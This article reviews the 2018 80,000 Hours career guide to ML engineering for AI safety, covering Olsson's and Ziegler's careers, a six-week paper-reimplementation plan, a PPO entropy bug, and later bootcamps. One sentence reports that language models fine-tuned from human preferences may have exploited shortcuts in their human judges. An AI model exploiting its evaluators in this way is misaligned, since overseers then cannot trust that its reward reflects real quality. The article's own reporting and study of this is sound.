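# The 2018 80,000 Hours guide to machine learning engineering for AI safety, by Catherine Olsson with Daniel Ziegler

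## What the guide was and whom it was for

80,000 Hours' *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* (2018) is a short career guide for software engineers who want to work on AI safety, the effort to make sure AI systems do what people intend as they grow more powerful. Machine learning (ML) means building programs that learn from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. 80,000 Hours advises people on careers that do good, and is part of effective altruism (EA), a movement concerned with how to do the most good with limited time and money. The guide's central claim was that a good programmer did not need a doctorate to help, and that a few months of practice writing and fixing ML code could be enough to get a job on a safety research team.

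80,000 Hours credits the guide to "Catherine Olsson and the 80,000 Hours team" and dates it to November 2018. Daniel Ziegler is the guide's case study, not a co-author. He and Olsson were both guests on the podcast episode it accompanies, *PhD or programming?* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), published on 2 November. The interview lasts several hours and gives most of the reasoning behind the guide, which is mainly instructions and links. 80,000 Hours has edited the page since, and added a note in February 2022.

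### Olsson and Ziegler in 2018

Olsson and Ziegler had both studied computer science at MIT, and both had left PhD programs without finishing. Olsson spent three years on computational neuroscience at New York University, found the work solitary and slow to give feedback, and left with a master's degree. In the spring of 2016 she wrote to Greg Brockman, an MIT acquaintance who had helped start a small AI lab called OpenAI, to ask whether it had any jobs. OpenAI gave her a trial task and then hired her as a software engineer. She worked on Universe, a project to turn any computer game into a training environment for AI, and on the system that measured the progress of OpenAI's bots for the team game Dota 2. By the time of the interview she had moved to Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, as a research software engineer.

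Ziegler's route was quicker. His undergraduate research was in formal verification, where he helped prove mathematically that a file system would never lose data. Stanford admitted him to an ML doctorate although he had hardly done any ML. He went on leave after two weeks. He had a lot of catching up to do and no research plan of his own that he believed in, and an analysis of his genetic data had raised a false alarm about a rare heart condition. After a couple of months off, he prepared for six weeks, applied to OpenAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, and received offers from both. He joined OpenAI's safety team in May 2018 as its first research engineer. The team had about six people when he gave the interview.

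Two such careers are only limited evidence that other people could do the same. Ziegler already had research experience, enough savings or support to study full time, and advice from the head of the team he wanted to join. Olsson herself said that OpenAI would not have been hiring quickly if she had left graduate school in a different year, and she asked listeners who were struggling not to assume that they lacked the skill. When Wiblin asked whether others could move as fast, Ziegler answered that few people had tried.

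### What the two of them worked on

Ziegler's team used deep reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, as OpenAI's *Key Concepts in RL* sets it out, a program called an agent observes its environment, chooses an action and receives a number, the reward, that measures how well things are going. The rule by which it chooses is its policy, written π(a|s), the probability of taking action a in situation s. In the Atari game Breakout, for example, a policy could take in the pixels on the screen and give a probability to each way of moving the paddle. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return,

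J(π) = E[R(τ)],

where τ is one whole run of play under that policy and R(τ) is the total reward collected in it. The word "deep" means that neural networks do the work, so that training consists of adjusting the network's many internal numbers until the good actions become more likely.

A game's score can serve as a reward, but most tasks that people care about have no score, so the OpenAI safety team was trying to learn the reward from human judgement. In an experiment from before Ziegler joined, which he described in the interview, the team showed people pairs of clips of a simulated one-legged robot and asked which was the better backflip. A reward learned from a few hundred answers worked much better than one written by hand. In 2018 Ziegler and about three colleagues were starting to apply the idea to language. In September 2019, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues reported in *Fine-Tuning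 Language Models from Human Preferences* that they had got good results on the style of a text from only 5,000 human comparisons. Summarising was harder. With 60,000 comparisons, the models copied whole sentences from the source and may have been exploiting shortcuts that the human judges took. Ziegler, the paper's first-named author, had known only basic ML about twenty months earlier, in January 2018.

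Olsson was on Ian Goodfellow's team at Google Brain, which worked on adversarial machine learning. Its best-known object is the adversarial example, an input that someone has altered very slightly so as to make a model answer wrongly. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, give the usual illustration: a network correctly labels a picture of a panda, then gives a different and wrong label to a second picture that a person cannot tell from the first. A recipe for making such pictures had come from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It adds to the picture x the change

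η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)),

where J is here the model's error (not the return above), θ its internal numbers, y the right label and ε a small constant. Every pixel moves by the same small amount ε, in whichever direction makes the error worse. For a simple linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, these nudges add up to a shift of εmn in the output, which is large when n is large even though no single pixel has changed much. On images of handwritten digits, with a change that left the digits readable to people, the method made one simple classifier wrong 99.9% of the time.

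Olsson called failures caused by slight changes to every pixel of an image a useful toy problem, though she did not think real systems were likely to fail this way. The failures were evidence that models had not learned the concepts people hoped they had, and they gave researchers a well-defined problem on which to improve their methods.

### Engineers, scientists and four kinds of skill

Research teams of this sort had two main job titles. A research engineer mainly built, ran and debugged experiments, while a research scientist also chose the questions and led projects. In practice the roles overlapped. Ziegler guessed that perhaps 75% of an ML researcher's work was the same as an engineer's, such as implementing models, running experiments and fixing bugs. The scientist also contributed close knowledge of the literature and ideas about where to go next. At OpenAI, Ziegler mostly implemented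 other people's ideas but decided which experiment to run next.

Olsson thought the titles a poor guide for someone planning what to learn. Near the end of the interview she proposed sorting the work into four kinds of skill:

- ordinary software engineering, such as a dashboard where researchers follow their experiments or a system for collecting feedback from people
- ML implementation, which means turning an idea for an algorithm into working code and finding out why the code does not give the expected results
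- research direction, the choice of which problems and approaches are likely to pay off
- ML theory, for instance proving a limit on how well any system could learn under given assumptions

Every job mixes software engineering, implementation, research direction and theory. A research engineer mostly does implementation, with some software engineering and some research direction, while a scientist is more likely to be strong in research direction and theory. The mix depends as much on the problem as on the job title. Making reinforcement learning run faster on more machines probably needs no theory, whereas an impossibility proof about adversarial examples needs a great deal. The guide prepares its reader for software engineering and implementation. It contains almost nothing on how to choose a research question, and Olsson advised against attempting novel research at this stage.

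### Entry criteria and job listings

80,000 Hours set four requirements for readers: a bachelor's degree in computer science or another technical field, or comparable experience; enough knowledge of software engineering to pass a Google interview; an interest in working on AI safety; and, usually, a willingness to move to London or the San Francisco Bay Area. The guide divides the jobs into those that called for no ML experience and those that did, but lists the requirements for both in identical words. An engineer who met them could apply for the first group right away, but could expect to study for a few months before applying for the second.

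Three employers had openings in the first group. OpenAI's safety team wanted a software engineer to build interfaces that let people take part in training, and to collect data for larger language models. MIRI was hiring software engineers. Ought, a small organisation that ran experiments on splitting hard questions into pieces for many people to answer, wanted research engineers keen on functional programming and compilers.

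The second group had four listings. DeepMind, a London lab owned by Google's parent company, was recruiting for its Technical AGI Safety team and for a team that worked on proving properties of neural networks. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can do. OpenAI wanted ML engineers for alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the right aims, and for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a network. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley offered research engineers visiting posts of one to two years. Google AI had no safety team but was listed because some of its researchers worked on robustness, security, interpretability and learning from human feedback.

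The Google interview was a helpful benchmark because many readers would know whether they could pass one, but not every organisation used it. Nate Soares (2018) wrote in *2018 update our new research directions* that MIRI wanted people at the level of a "high-end Google programmer" and did not require a PhD, a background in ML or research experience. That is a higher bar than getting hired at Google, and a programmer who merely met the guide's four requirements might well have fallen short. MIRI also ran a retraining programme, through which it sometimes helped skilled programmers take time off to study.

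The field looked more closed to a less specialised programmer than the guide suggests. In *There are currently more than 100 open EA aligned tech jobs*, a former web development bootcamp student recalled leaving a 2018 effective altruism conference in London with the impression that software engineers could help the movement only by donating money. Safety research existed, but a standard web developer lacked the skills for it.

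### The steps, in order

The guide starts with a quick test of whether the reader would like the work. Debugging ML code differs from ordinary debugging, and 80,000 Hours recommended two blog posts that describe how, Matthew Rahtz's account of reproducing a reinforcement learning paper and S. Zayd Enam's essay on why machine learning is hard. This was sensible because some people do dislike the work. Ziegler mentioned good software engineers who had done trials on the OpenAI safety team and decided that ML was too much of a pain.

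The reader should next learn the basics by spending a few hours a week on one of two free online courses, from fast.ai or Google. After that, the reader should learn to implement and debug ML algorithms, mainly by reading the main papers of one subfield and reimplementing a few of its foundational algorithms. The suggested subfields were deep reinforcement learning, defences against adversarial examples, proofs about neural networks, and interpretability. At the same stage, the reader should write to the team they hope to join, describe their study plan and ask for comments. Olsson stressed this more than anything else in the interview. She had seen people take on enormous reading lists when half or more of the material was unnecessary, and someone on the team could tell them what to skip in one email.

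The next step was to apply for jobs. The guide advised applicants to large companies to name the research areas that interested them, after checking that the company worked on those areas. Mentioning "value alignment" would not help at a firm where nobody studied it. Anyone who could not get a safety job yet could take another job that taught relevant skills, or a one-year residency at Google, OpenAI, Facebook, Uber or Microsoft. Research engineering jobs outside safety were also an option, although 80,000 Hours expected more competition for them than for safety jobs.

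All this takes time and some money, and Olsson considered time the main barrier. When asked what fraction of software developers could make such a move, she went "out on a limb" and said most of them could, if they had the freedom to retrain. The guide therefore begins with ways to learn without quitting a job. Large technology companies ran internal courses and full-time ML rotations. Engineers elsewhere could ask their manager for a fifth of the working week to test whether ML would improve an existing product. A laptop was enough for simple problems, and free trials or student credits could cover some of the cost of renting computing power for bigger ones. Readers who had to quit and could not live on savings could apply to the Effective Altruism Grants programme, but only when it next opened.

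### Why teams were short of engineers

Some safety research needed engineers to build what researchers had already thought of. Researchers on OpenAI's team, including Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving, had schemes for training AI from human feedback, but coding took time away from working on those schemes. Ziegler did that coding for them. He believed that if OpenAI had not hired him, the team would have had one fewer research engineer for at least half a year. There were also jobs for people who knew no ML, such as building a website to gather human judgements or making experiments run faster.

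MIRI had also come to need engineers, but for a different reason. Soares explained that it had previously known how to speed up its research only with a rather unusual kind of mathematician. Its newer work involved writing software to test the researchers' intuitions, much of it in the programming language Haskell, so good engineers from many backgrounds could now contribute.

Engineers were in acutely short supply, but there were few jobs for them. Soares counted four teams in the world dedicated to technical alignment: MIRI, the Berkeley centre, and the safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind. OpenAI's team had gained a second engineer two weeks before the interview and expected another the week after, and Ziegler thought it might raise its hiring standards if hiring went well. Olsson's team also lacked time for training. It had plenty more work it could do, but the people able to train newcomers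 were already giving all the time they wanted to.

These jobs were not interchangeable. Olsson said that "AI safety" "is not one thing" but a community of people who liked the phrase, and they worked in fields with little in common. Some at MIRI proved theorems in decision theory, which is very different from training agents on human feedback or from Olsson's own work on robustness. Some questions were ready for engineers to work on, while others had no agreed method yet and needed an experienced researcher to find one. Someone who planned only to "get good at ML" and "work on AI safety" could therefore read for months without being ready for any particular job. The preparation for a specific job could be narrow. Olsson had never implemented PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, because none of her projects had required it, whereas Ziegler had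 spent more effort on it than on any other algorithm.

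## How the study plan worked: reimplementing papers for six weeks

The main step in the guide's plan was to read a few dozen key papers from one subfield and then write working code for the algorithms those papers relied on most. 80,000 Hours estimated that this would take at least 200 hours of focused work, based on the experience of people who had done it.

The guide required only reimplementation, which means writing working code for a published algorithm. Replication is more demanding because the code must also reach the results reported in the paper.

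### Why novelty, breadth and a safety theme could wait

At this stage, readers needed practice at writing and debugging ML code, and something to show for it in a job interview. They did not need to follow the latest papers, invent algorithms or choose a project about safety. 80,000 Hours thought established algorithms were probably better for learning than anything safety-related. It gave no reason, but an obvious one is that a famous algorithm comes with published scores and usually with public code, so a beginner can check a failing program against them. When a new algorithm fails, the idea itself may be at fault.

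Olsson also worried about beginners who insist on a safety theme. She cited a blog post by the researcher Andrew Critch, who warned that people under pressure to be useful immediately may convince themselves that whatever they are doing is relevant to AI safety. Ziegler added that it was hard to learn to do research and to work on safety at the same time. Paul Christiano, his colleague at OpenAI, had first earned a doctorate in theoretical computer science.

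Olsson's rule for keeping the reading under control was to replace "learn X" with "learn to do X". People can't tell when they have finished learning reinforcement learning, but they can see how far they have got in making one particular algorithm play Atari games. Ziegler approached the mathematics the same way, filling gaps as he met them. He said the job required basic probability, a good grasp of linear algebra, and enough calculus to find a gradient, the list of slopes used to adjust a network's numbers during training.

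Olsson and Ziegler differed a little on how much the choice of subfield mattered. Ziegler thought he could just as well have reimplemented papers on generative adversarial networks, in which two networks train against each other, because he mainly learned the workflow. Olsson's advice to ask the team what to study is safer for someone with a particular job in mind. OpenAI asked research engineering candidates to write a good deal of ML code in the interview, and Ziegler had practised the kind his interviewers used.

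### Ziegler's six weeks

Dario Amodei, who led OpenAI's safety team, sent Ziegler a list of about fifty key papers in deep reinforcement learning and told him to read them and implement some. Josh Achiam, a researcher on the team, had compiled the list. Ziegler and a housemate read 20 to 30 papers, at one or two a day. They each read a paper alone for about an hour and a half, then discussed it for half an hour, for a total of 40 to 60 hours. Coding took up much more of the six weeks. They wrote their code in Python with TensorFlow, Google's software library for building neural networks.

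They implemented algorithms from two families, Q-learning and policy gradient methods. Q-learning estimates Q(s, a), the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and plays well afterwards, and then chooses the action with the highest estimate. DQN, the deep Q-network, makes these estimates with a neural network. The housemates also built some of its extensions, including prioritized replay, which retrains the network more often on the past moves it predicted worst, and double DQN, which reduces DQN's tendency to overestimate. Policy gradient methods adjust the policy directly, making actions that turned out better than expected more likely. From this family they implemented A2C (advantage actor-critic), PPO, and DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), which suits actions that vary continuously, such as the force at a robot's joint.

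Each algorithm took 2 to 10 days, and they worked on several at once while experiments ran. They tried each one in a very easy environment first, then in harder ones. The environments ranged from CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, to Atari games such as Breakout. An environment that is easy for one algorithm can be hard for another. For example, some algorithms struggle with CartPole, which looks trivial, because an episode lasts many steps. Once an algorithm partly worked, they looked for the remaining bugs by rereading the code and tracking measurements of the training run, rather than relying on adjusting settings.

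Six weeks of five eight-hour days come to 240 hours, not far above the guide's minimum of 200. But Ziegler worked 12 hours a day in some of those weeks. With weekends off, three such weeks would bring the total to 300 hours, and six would bring it to 360. He therefore probably spent 1.2 to 1.8 times the minimum. An engineer who could study ten hours a week alongside a job would need 20 weeks to reach 200 hours and 30 weeks to reach 300.

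Even these figures look low for someone working alone, because Ziegler worked with a housemate. The two kept very different sleep schedules, and Ziegler estimated that between them they coded or debugged for about 16 hours a day. At that pace, an algorithm that took two days required about 32 hours of work, or four ordinary working days.

### A week on one bug

PPO was the algorithm they pushed furthest, because they wanted to match the scores of Baselines, OpenAI's public reference implementations. PPO compares the new policy with the old one that collected the data, using the ratio ρ = π_new(a|s) / π_old(a|s). It then maximises the average of

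min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A),

where the advantage A is how much better the action turned out than expected, and "clip" holds ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Baselines used ε = 0.1 for Atari. An action that went well then earns no further credit once its probability has risen by 10%, which discourages the policy from changing too much on the strength of one batch of games.

A policy can still settle on one action too early and stop trying the others. PPO therefore adds a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probabilities:

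H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ.

Entropy is zero when the policy always picks the same action, and highest when all actions are equally likely. For Atari games, Baselines added 0.01 times the entropy to the objective, which was enough to keep the agent exploring.

In the housemates' program, the entropy kept collapsing. They eventually turned the entropy bonus all the way up and saw no change, so they knew it was having no effect on training. It took them a week to trace the fault to a TensorFlow function, softmax_cross_entropy_with_logits, which did not pass gradients back through one of its inputs.

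The function computes the cross-entropy C = −Σ qᵢ log pᵢ between a set of label probabilities q and the network's own probabilities p. The network first produces a raw score zᵢ, called a logit, for each action, and turns the scores into probabilities by pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ). A programmer who wants the entropy can supply the policy as both p and q, since C is then equal to H. The number that comes out is correct, but the gradient is wrong. If no gradient passes through the labels, the slope of C with respect to each logit is

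∂C/∂zᵢ = pᵢ − qᵢ,

and when q = p this is pᵢ − pᵢ = 0 for every action. A bonus a thousand times larger still contributes a gradient of zero.

The correct calculation lets the labels change along with the logits, and gives

∂H/∂zᵢ = −pᵢ(log pᵢ + H).

Suppose the policy chooses between two actions with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. Its entropy is about 0.50. The slope of the entropy with respect to each action's logit is −0.8 × (−0.223 + 0.500) ≈ −0.22 for the first action and −0.2 × (−1.609 + 0.500) ≈ +0.22 for the second, so the entropy bonus should lower the first action's logit and raise the second's.

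This derivation is a reconstruction based on Ziegler's description of the bug in the interview, where he did not go through the code. It agrees with TensorFlow's documentation for *softmax_cross_entropy_with_logits*, where the developers mark the function as deprecated and say future versions will let gradients flow into the labels.

The program never crashed, and on this reconstruction even the entropy it reported was right. Olsson explained that a software engineer's usual habits fail here because, when a number comes out too big, no single line of code made it so. Her remedy was to run very crude tests, such as checking whether a model could memorise its training data. Turning the bonus all the way up was a test of the same kind. The bug also illustrates her view that understanding what a gradient is matters more than being able to calculate one by hand, since TensorFlow does the calculation.

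### What the papers left out

After the housemates fixed their bugs, their program still scored lower than Baselines. They compared the two programs and found differences in how each prepared the Atari screen, which affected the score more than the bugs had. Once every four frames, Baselines converted the image to greyscale and took the brighter value of each pixel over two successive frames. It gave the network the last four results together.

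*The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization*, a 2022 post in the blog track of the machine learning conference ICLR, explains the reasons for these steps. The Atari 2600 could draw only a limited number of objects at once, so in some games certain objects appear only in every other frame. Combining two frames keeps them from flickering out of view. Stacking four frames shows which way an object is moving, which a single frame cannot do.

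Nine of the 37 details apply only to Atari. One of them makes the agent press the fire button in games that need it to start, and apparently nobody at OpenAI or DeepMind knew where that step came from. The standard Ziegler was aiming for also changed between versions of OpenAI's own PPO code. The ICLR Blog Track post lists average Breakout scores of about 275, 114 and 409 for three of them. The post's finished Atari program has only 339 lines, so the difficulty has little to do with the amount of code.

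Researchers had noticed the problem before the guide came out. Roderick, MacGlashan and Tellex (2017), in *Implementing the Deep Q-Network*, reproduced DQN and remarked that original papers cannot always describe every important setting and software solution. The clearest measurement came two years after Ziegler's six weeks. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, found nine additions in the Baselines code for PPO that its paper had barely described or had left out, such as rescaling the rewards and gradually lowering the learning rate. They ran PPO and its predecessor TRPO (trust region policy optimization) with and without such additions on three simulated walking and hopping tasks, and trained at least 80 agents for each average:

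| Average reward | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the additions | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without them | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with the additions | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without them | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |

The additions raised the score of both algorithms on every task. On Hopper, plain PPO beat plain TRPO by about 100 points, while the additions raised PPO's score by about 370 points and TRPO's by about 420. Someone who coded only the idea in the PPO paper would have missed most of PPO's advantage. Engstrom and colleagues could test every combination of only four of the nine additions, and their results cover simulated robots, not Atari. They thanked a reader for finding a bug in their first implementation of the two algorithms.

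80,000 Hours gave readers Matthew Rahtz's post *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (2018) as a taste of the work. It describes how Rahtz, as a side project, rebuilt the system for learning from human preferences that had produced the backflip. He planned on three months and took eight. Getting the program to work in a supposedly simple environment took four times as long as writing it. He lost a couple of months because he had forgotten to rescale the inputs to part of the system. He also spent about $850 on computing, partly because the same settings could work in one run and fail in the next. When he reran three copies of a job that had once succeeded, only one succeeded.

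Rahtz became a much better ML engineer but hardly a better researcher, although he had wanted to improve at research. He thought reading influential papers and writing critiques of them might have helped his research more. His experience is a reason for aspiring research scientists to be wary of the method, but it supports the guide's use of it for engineers.

Other people had the same kind of trouble with code Ziegler wrote later. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) describes an attempt to reproduce his 2019 work on human preferences, an early example of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The team matched the original results on writing style, but only after finding that one setting of the optimiser, the routine that adjusts the network, has different effects in TensorFlow and in the newer library PyTorch. With PyTorch's version, the policy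 changed about six times as much early in training, by one standard measure. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) lists such subtle details first among the reasons outsiders found OpenAI's later RLHF systems hard to reproduce.

### Caveats from the interview

The guide gives a more confident account of Ziegler's preparation than he did. 80,000 Hours reported that he wished he had spent "a little more time" on fundamentals but that the process had prepared him well. In the interview that Wiblin and Harris published, he called his knowledge "pretty shaky" at the end of the six weeks and said he had skated past many of the basics when OpenAI interviewed him. According to the guide, his PPO program came close to the Baselines scores. Ziegler said that after a week it still did not quite match them, so his best-known exercise was not strictly a replication. He still got the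 job, so a reader who falls slightly short of a published score need not despair.

Ziegler also said he had been lucky and had not felt confident until the offers arrived. He expected most people to need longer, because he had a housemate to work with and a reading list from the man who ran the team. The capable engineers who tried the work at OpenAI and gave it up had at least found out quickly that it did not suit them, and one of them went on to MIRI.

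Olsson thought that reimplementing papers, the plan's central exercise, could confuse beginners, because it is not clear where to start or how to tell whether they are making progress. She suggested a structured course such as fast.ai for people who found this a barrier. She had often learned more from public code than from papers, by reading it line by line and asking why the programmer had made each choice. Ziegler agreed that reimplementation was really hard without code to consult. The guide mentions the Baselines code only in the case study, not in the instructions, which is a serious omission given how much the papers left out. A beginner working from papers alone could spend weeks looking for a bug caused by a detail the paper never mentioned.

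They also disagreed somewhat about how soon the exercise shows whether someone is suited to the job. Ziegler thought a couple of days of trying to replicate a paper would show whether a person found the work unbearable. Wiblin then brought up a test he attributed to Christiano, in which a candidate has a set number of hours to implement a model from a paper. Olsson replied that an OpenAI engineer had once needed a month to debug one algorithm. A few days are a poor measure of ability, though they may be enough for someone to find out whether they hate the work.

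### What Olsson and Ziegler did next

In his 2019 experiments, Ziegler trained language models with PPO, the algorithm that had taken him the most effort. Olsson later moved to Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, and in 2022 was the first-named author of its paper on induction heads. These are parts of a language model that find an earlier appearance of the current word and predict that the same word will follow it again. Olsson and her colleagues argued that induction heads may account for much of a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its prompt. They had strong evidence for this in small models, but mainly correlations in large ones.

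Both careers show that people could do substantial research in this field without a doctorate, but they are much weaker evidence for the six-week plan. Olsson never followed it. OpenAI hired her after a trial task, and she learned most of her TensorFlow after joining Google Brain. Ziegler did follow it, but 80,000 Hours wrote about him because he had succeeded. His housemate, who worked through the same papers and bugs, would be a natural comparison, but there is no record in the guide or the interview of whether the housemate ever applied for a job in the field. To work out a success rate, 80,000 Hours would have had to track everyone who started the plan, including those who gave up.

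## What later entry guides kept and changed, 2019 to 2024

Later writers kept the guide's main exercise, reimplementing published papers. They changed the advice on which papers to start with, how much help a learner should have and when to give up. Some credited Olsson or referred readers to the guide. Others gave similar advice without mentioning the guide, and may have learned it from the same few employers.

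### Carey's one-month trial

In November 2019 Bye published *Ryan Carey on how to transition from being a software engineer*, which contains Carey's advice to engineers who wanted to quit their jobs and apply to safety teams. Carey was a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and sometimes coached people for 80,000 Hours.

Carey told engineers to spend a month trying to replicate a paper from the safety workshop at NeurIPS, a major ML conference. A first replication normally took one to six weeks of full-time work, and someone who needed much longer probably had to build up those skills before working in the field. Meanwhile, the engineer could apply for internships at safety organisations. Carey advised anyone who failed to get one to look for ordinary ML jobs or internships, and after that to consider a master's degree. If that failed too, Carey suggested replicating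 papers for three months, posting the code on GitHub, and then applying again. Carey thought six months of this was much more often the right choice than six months of maths. Engineers who still had no internship, no reasonably good ML job and no place on a top-50 master's programme were advised to consider other useful software work, or earning money to donate.

The stopping point was an improvement, because 80,000 Hours had told unsuccessful applicants to get relevant experience and move to safety later, but not how to tell that the plan had failed. Carey's choice of paper is more doubtful, because beginners often find it harder to check their work against a recent workshop paper than against the famous algorithms the guide recommended.

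Carey valued replications mainly as evidence for employers, saying they "pad CVs but aren't of great interest otherwise". Bye showed the advice to Ziegler, who agreed but suggested also reading a variety of papers and roughly reimplementing a few, without trying to match their results. Ziegler had done much the same with everything but PPO. Bye recommended the interview to readers but did not attribute any of Carey's steps to the guide, so the documented link between the guide and this advice is through Ziegler.

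### Jones's case for engineers and the 2022 note

Two years later the demand for engineers had grown. Jones (2021) wrote in *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers* that a shortage of great engineers was holding back safety work at Anthropic, where Jones worked, and at several other safety organisations. Demand had grown because GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in May 2020, might already have some of the faults people feared in future systems, so researchers could look for them by experiment. Jones exaggerated how new this was, because Ziegler's team had been running experiments in 2018, but the scale was new. Jones described projects with hundreds of thousands to millions of lines of code, compared with a few hundred for a PPO program.

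Jones's proposed test for applicants was whether they could, in a few weeks, add a feature to a major ML library such as PyTorch or fix a serious bug in one. The big safety labs wanted to immediately interview anyone who could. Ziegler and his housemate had practised by writing small programs from scratch, but Jones wanted people who could find their way around a huge program that others had written. All of Anthropic's engineers had been great software engineers before they came to AI safety, and experience with ML research was welcome but not essential.

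In a later comment, Jones estimated that someone who already knew multivariable calculus, linear algebra and probability could learn ML in the equivalent of a few months of full-time work. Three months would be about 500 hours, well over twice the guide's minimum.

Jones planned a companion post on how to reach this standard, but found the topic much harder than expected. In the meantime, Jones sent readers to 80,000 Hours' guide to software engineering rather than to Olsson's guide. The documented influence is that of Jones's post on Olsson's guide. In February 2022, 80,000 Hours added a note to Olsson's guide, citing Jones's post as evidence that the need for software engineers seemed even greater than in 2018. In the same note, 80,000 Hours told readers that they needed less knowledge of AI safety than the guide implied.

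That last remark is a little puzzling, since the guide had asked only for an interest in safety and had told readers not to focus on it while they were learning. It is also hard to square with Jones's post. Jones asked potential applicants a second question, about their thoughts on AI and the future, and looked for a nuanced, well-thought-out answer. An engineer hoping to join Anthropic would have been unwise to skip the reading because of the note.

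### Rogers-Smith's guide and a course reading list

The clearest evidence of the guide's influence is *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment*, published in June 2022. In it, Rogers-Smith (2022) admitted to having "straight-up copied stuff" from seven people, including Olsson, and linked to her guide twice, once for help with replicating papers and once as career reading. Rogers-Smith did not say which passages were Olsson's, but the advice for engineers is very close to hers: replicate a few foundational papers in a subfield, and send a lab a specific plan before spending a couple of hundred hours on it.

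Rogers-Smith also made two points that the 2018 instructions did not. Rogers-Smith explained that starting with known algorithms helps because the learner can be sure the method works and knows what good performance looks like, and advised learners to find a public codebase, of the kind Ziegler had relied on, before starting.

The biggest change was that Rogers-Smith put language models at the top of the list of projects and wrote of the reinforcement learning ones, "I probably wouldn't start with these". Those included DQN and PPO, which had taken up much of Ziegler's six weeks. One of the harder language projects was to reproduce the fine-tuning from human preferences that Ziegler had published in 2019.

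The guide also became optional reading on a course. Ngo's 2022 *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum* includes a document called "Careers in alignment" in the seventh of its eight weeks. The document lists eleven readings, with Olsson's guide directly after Jones's post, and asks participants to choose two or three.

The same document begins with an extract from Gleave's *Careers in Beneficial AI Research*, which divides technical work into the same four kinds of skill that Olsson proposed in the 2018 interview. The match is too close to be a coincidence, but Gleave does not credit Olsson in the extract, and both may have taken the scheme from someone else.

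### From solitary replication to bootcamps

The guide left readers to find their own study partner, but from January 2022 bootcamps provided both partners and teachers. Redwood Research and Lightcone Infrastructure's *Apply to the ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) in Berkeley* (2021) invited about 20 people to three weeks of free teaching by engineers from alignment organisations, and 28 took part. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood, a safety research group, designed the curriculum with Ned Ruggeri, a co-founder of the coding school App Academy.

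Participants spent about eight hours a day on pair programming, in which two people work on the same code. Over three weeks of five or six days, that is about 120 to 144 hours, not counting lectures and reading. They implemented small pieces in a planned order. In the first week they wrote an image-recognition network, the routines that train networks, and a simple copy of part of PyTorch. In the second they rebuilt BERT and GPT-2, early language models from Google and OpenAI. They started reinforcement learning in the third week.

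This was a deliberate departure from replicating papers. In Redwood Research's *Apply to the second ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB 2) in Berkeley*, Shlegeris argued that people learn much faster from small exercises than from replicating a whole paper at once, because they find out sooner whether their code works. Redwood did not test this against any other method, but it is plausible given that Ziegler spent a week on a single bug.

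BERT and GPT-2 suit this kind of teaching particularly well. Both are transformers, the type of neural network behind most modern language models, and their developers have published the weights, the numbers each network learned in training. A student can write the network, load the published weights and compare its output with the original's. If the outputs differ, the code is wrong, and the student knows within minutes without training anything. A reinforcement learning program, by contrast, may have to run for hours, and a poor score at the end could come from a bug, a bad setting or bad luck.

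The comparison checks the network's output but not the gradients used in training, so it would have missed a bug like Ziegler's. MLAB partly addressed this by having participants write their own backpropagation, the procedure that calculates gradients.

Redwood Research hired three participants from the first round and three of the teaching assistants. A fourth participant turned down an offer. About two-thirds of the participants were students who could not start work immediately, so four offers to participants is a high number. But Redwood had chosen strong programmers from many more applicants than it had places for, and some of them might have got the jobs anyway.

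Other organisers copied the format. In 2023, Cambridge AI Safety Hub's *Apply to the Cambridge ML for Alignment Bootcamp (CaMLAB)* advertised a two-week version of MLAB for people with no ML experience. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, which McDougall founded, has lasted longer. Its second round, in 2023, aimed to give participants at least 240 hours of study, or six 40-hour weeks. ARENA drew its material from MLAB, a deep learning curriculum by the researcher Jacob Hilton, and feedback on its first round.

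None of these organisers credited Olsson's guide when describing their methods. Like the guide, the bootcamps teach by implementation and leave most safety topics for later, but their organisers acknowledge MLAB as the predecessor.

### Why 200 hours became 700 to 1,400

*Levelling Up in AI Safety Research Engineering* (Mukobi, September 2022) divided the route to a research engineering job into seven levels of at least 100 to 200 hours each. The total is at least 700 to 1,400 hours, or 16 to 32 months at ten hours a week. That is three and a half to seven times the 2018 guide's minimum.

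Most of the difference comes from where each plan starts and stops:

| Mukobi's level | Treatment in the 2018 guide |
|---|---|
| 1. AI safety fundamentals | An interest in the field is enough |
| 2. Software engineering | Readers already have it |
| 3. Machine learning | A separate step before the 200 hours |
| 4. Deep learning | Part of the 200 hours |
| 5. Understanding transformers | Absent |
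| 6. Reimplementing five or more papers | Part of the 200 hours, with fewer algorithms |
| 7. Original experiments | Unnecessary at this stage |

Mukobi estimated that Levels 4 and 6, which cover roughly what the guide covers in its 200 hours, take 200 to 400 hours. Adding transformers, which an applicant in 2022 could hardly ignore, raises the estimate to 300 to 600. So a good programmer with some ML needed perhaps 100 hours more than in 2018, and a complete beginner had always needed far more time than the guide's headline number suggested. The rough agreement between the two estimates is weak evidence, because Mukobi called the figures very rough and gave every level the same range. Mukobi had also not yet worked as a safety research engineer or done everything on the list.

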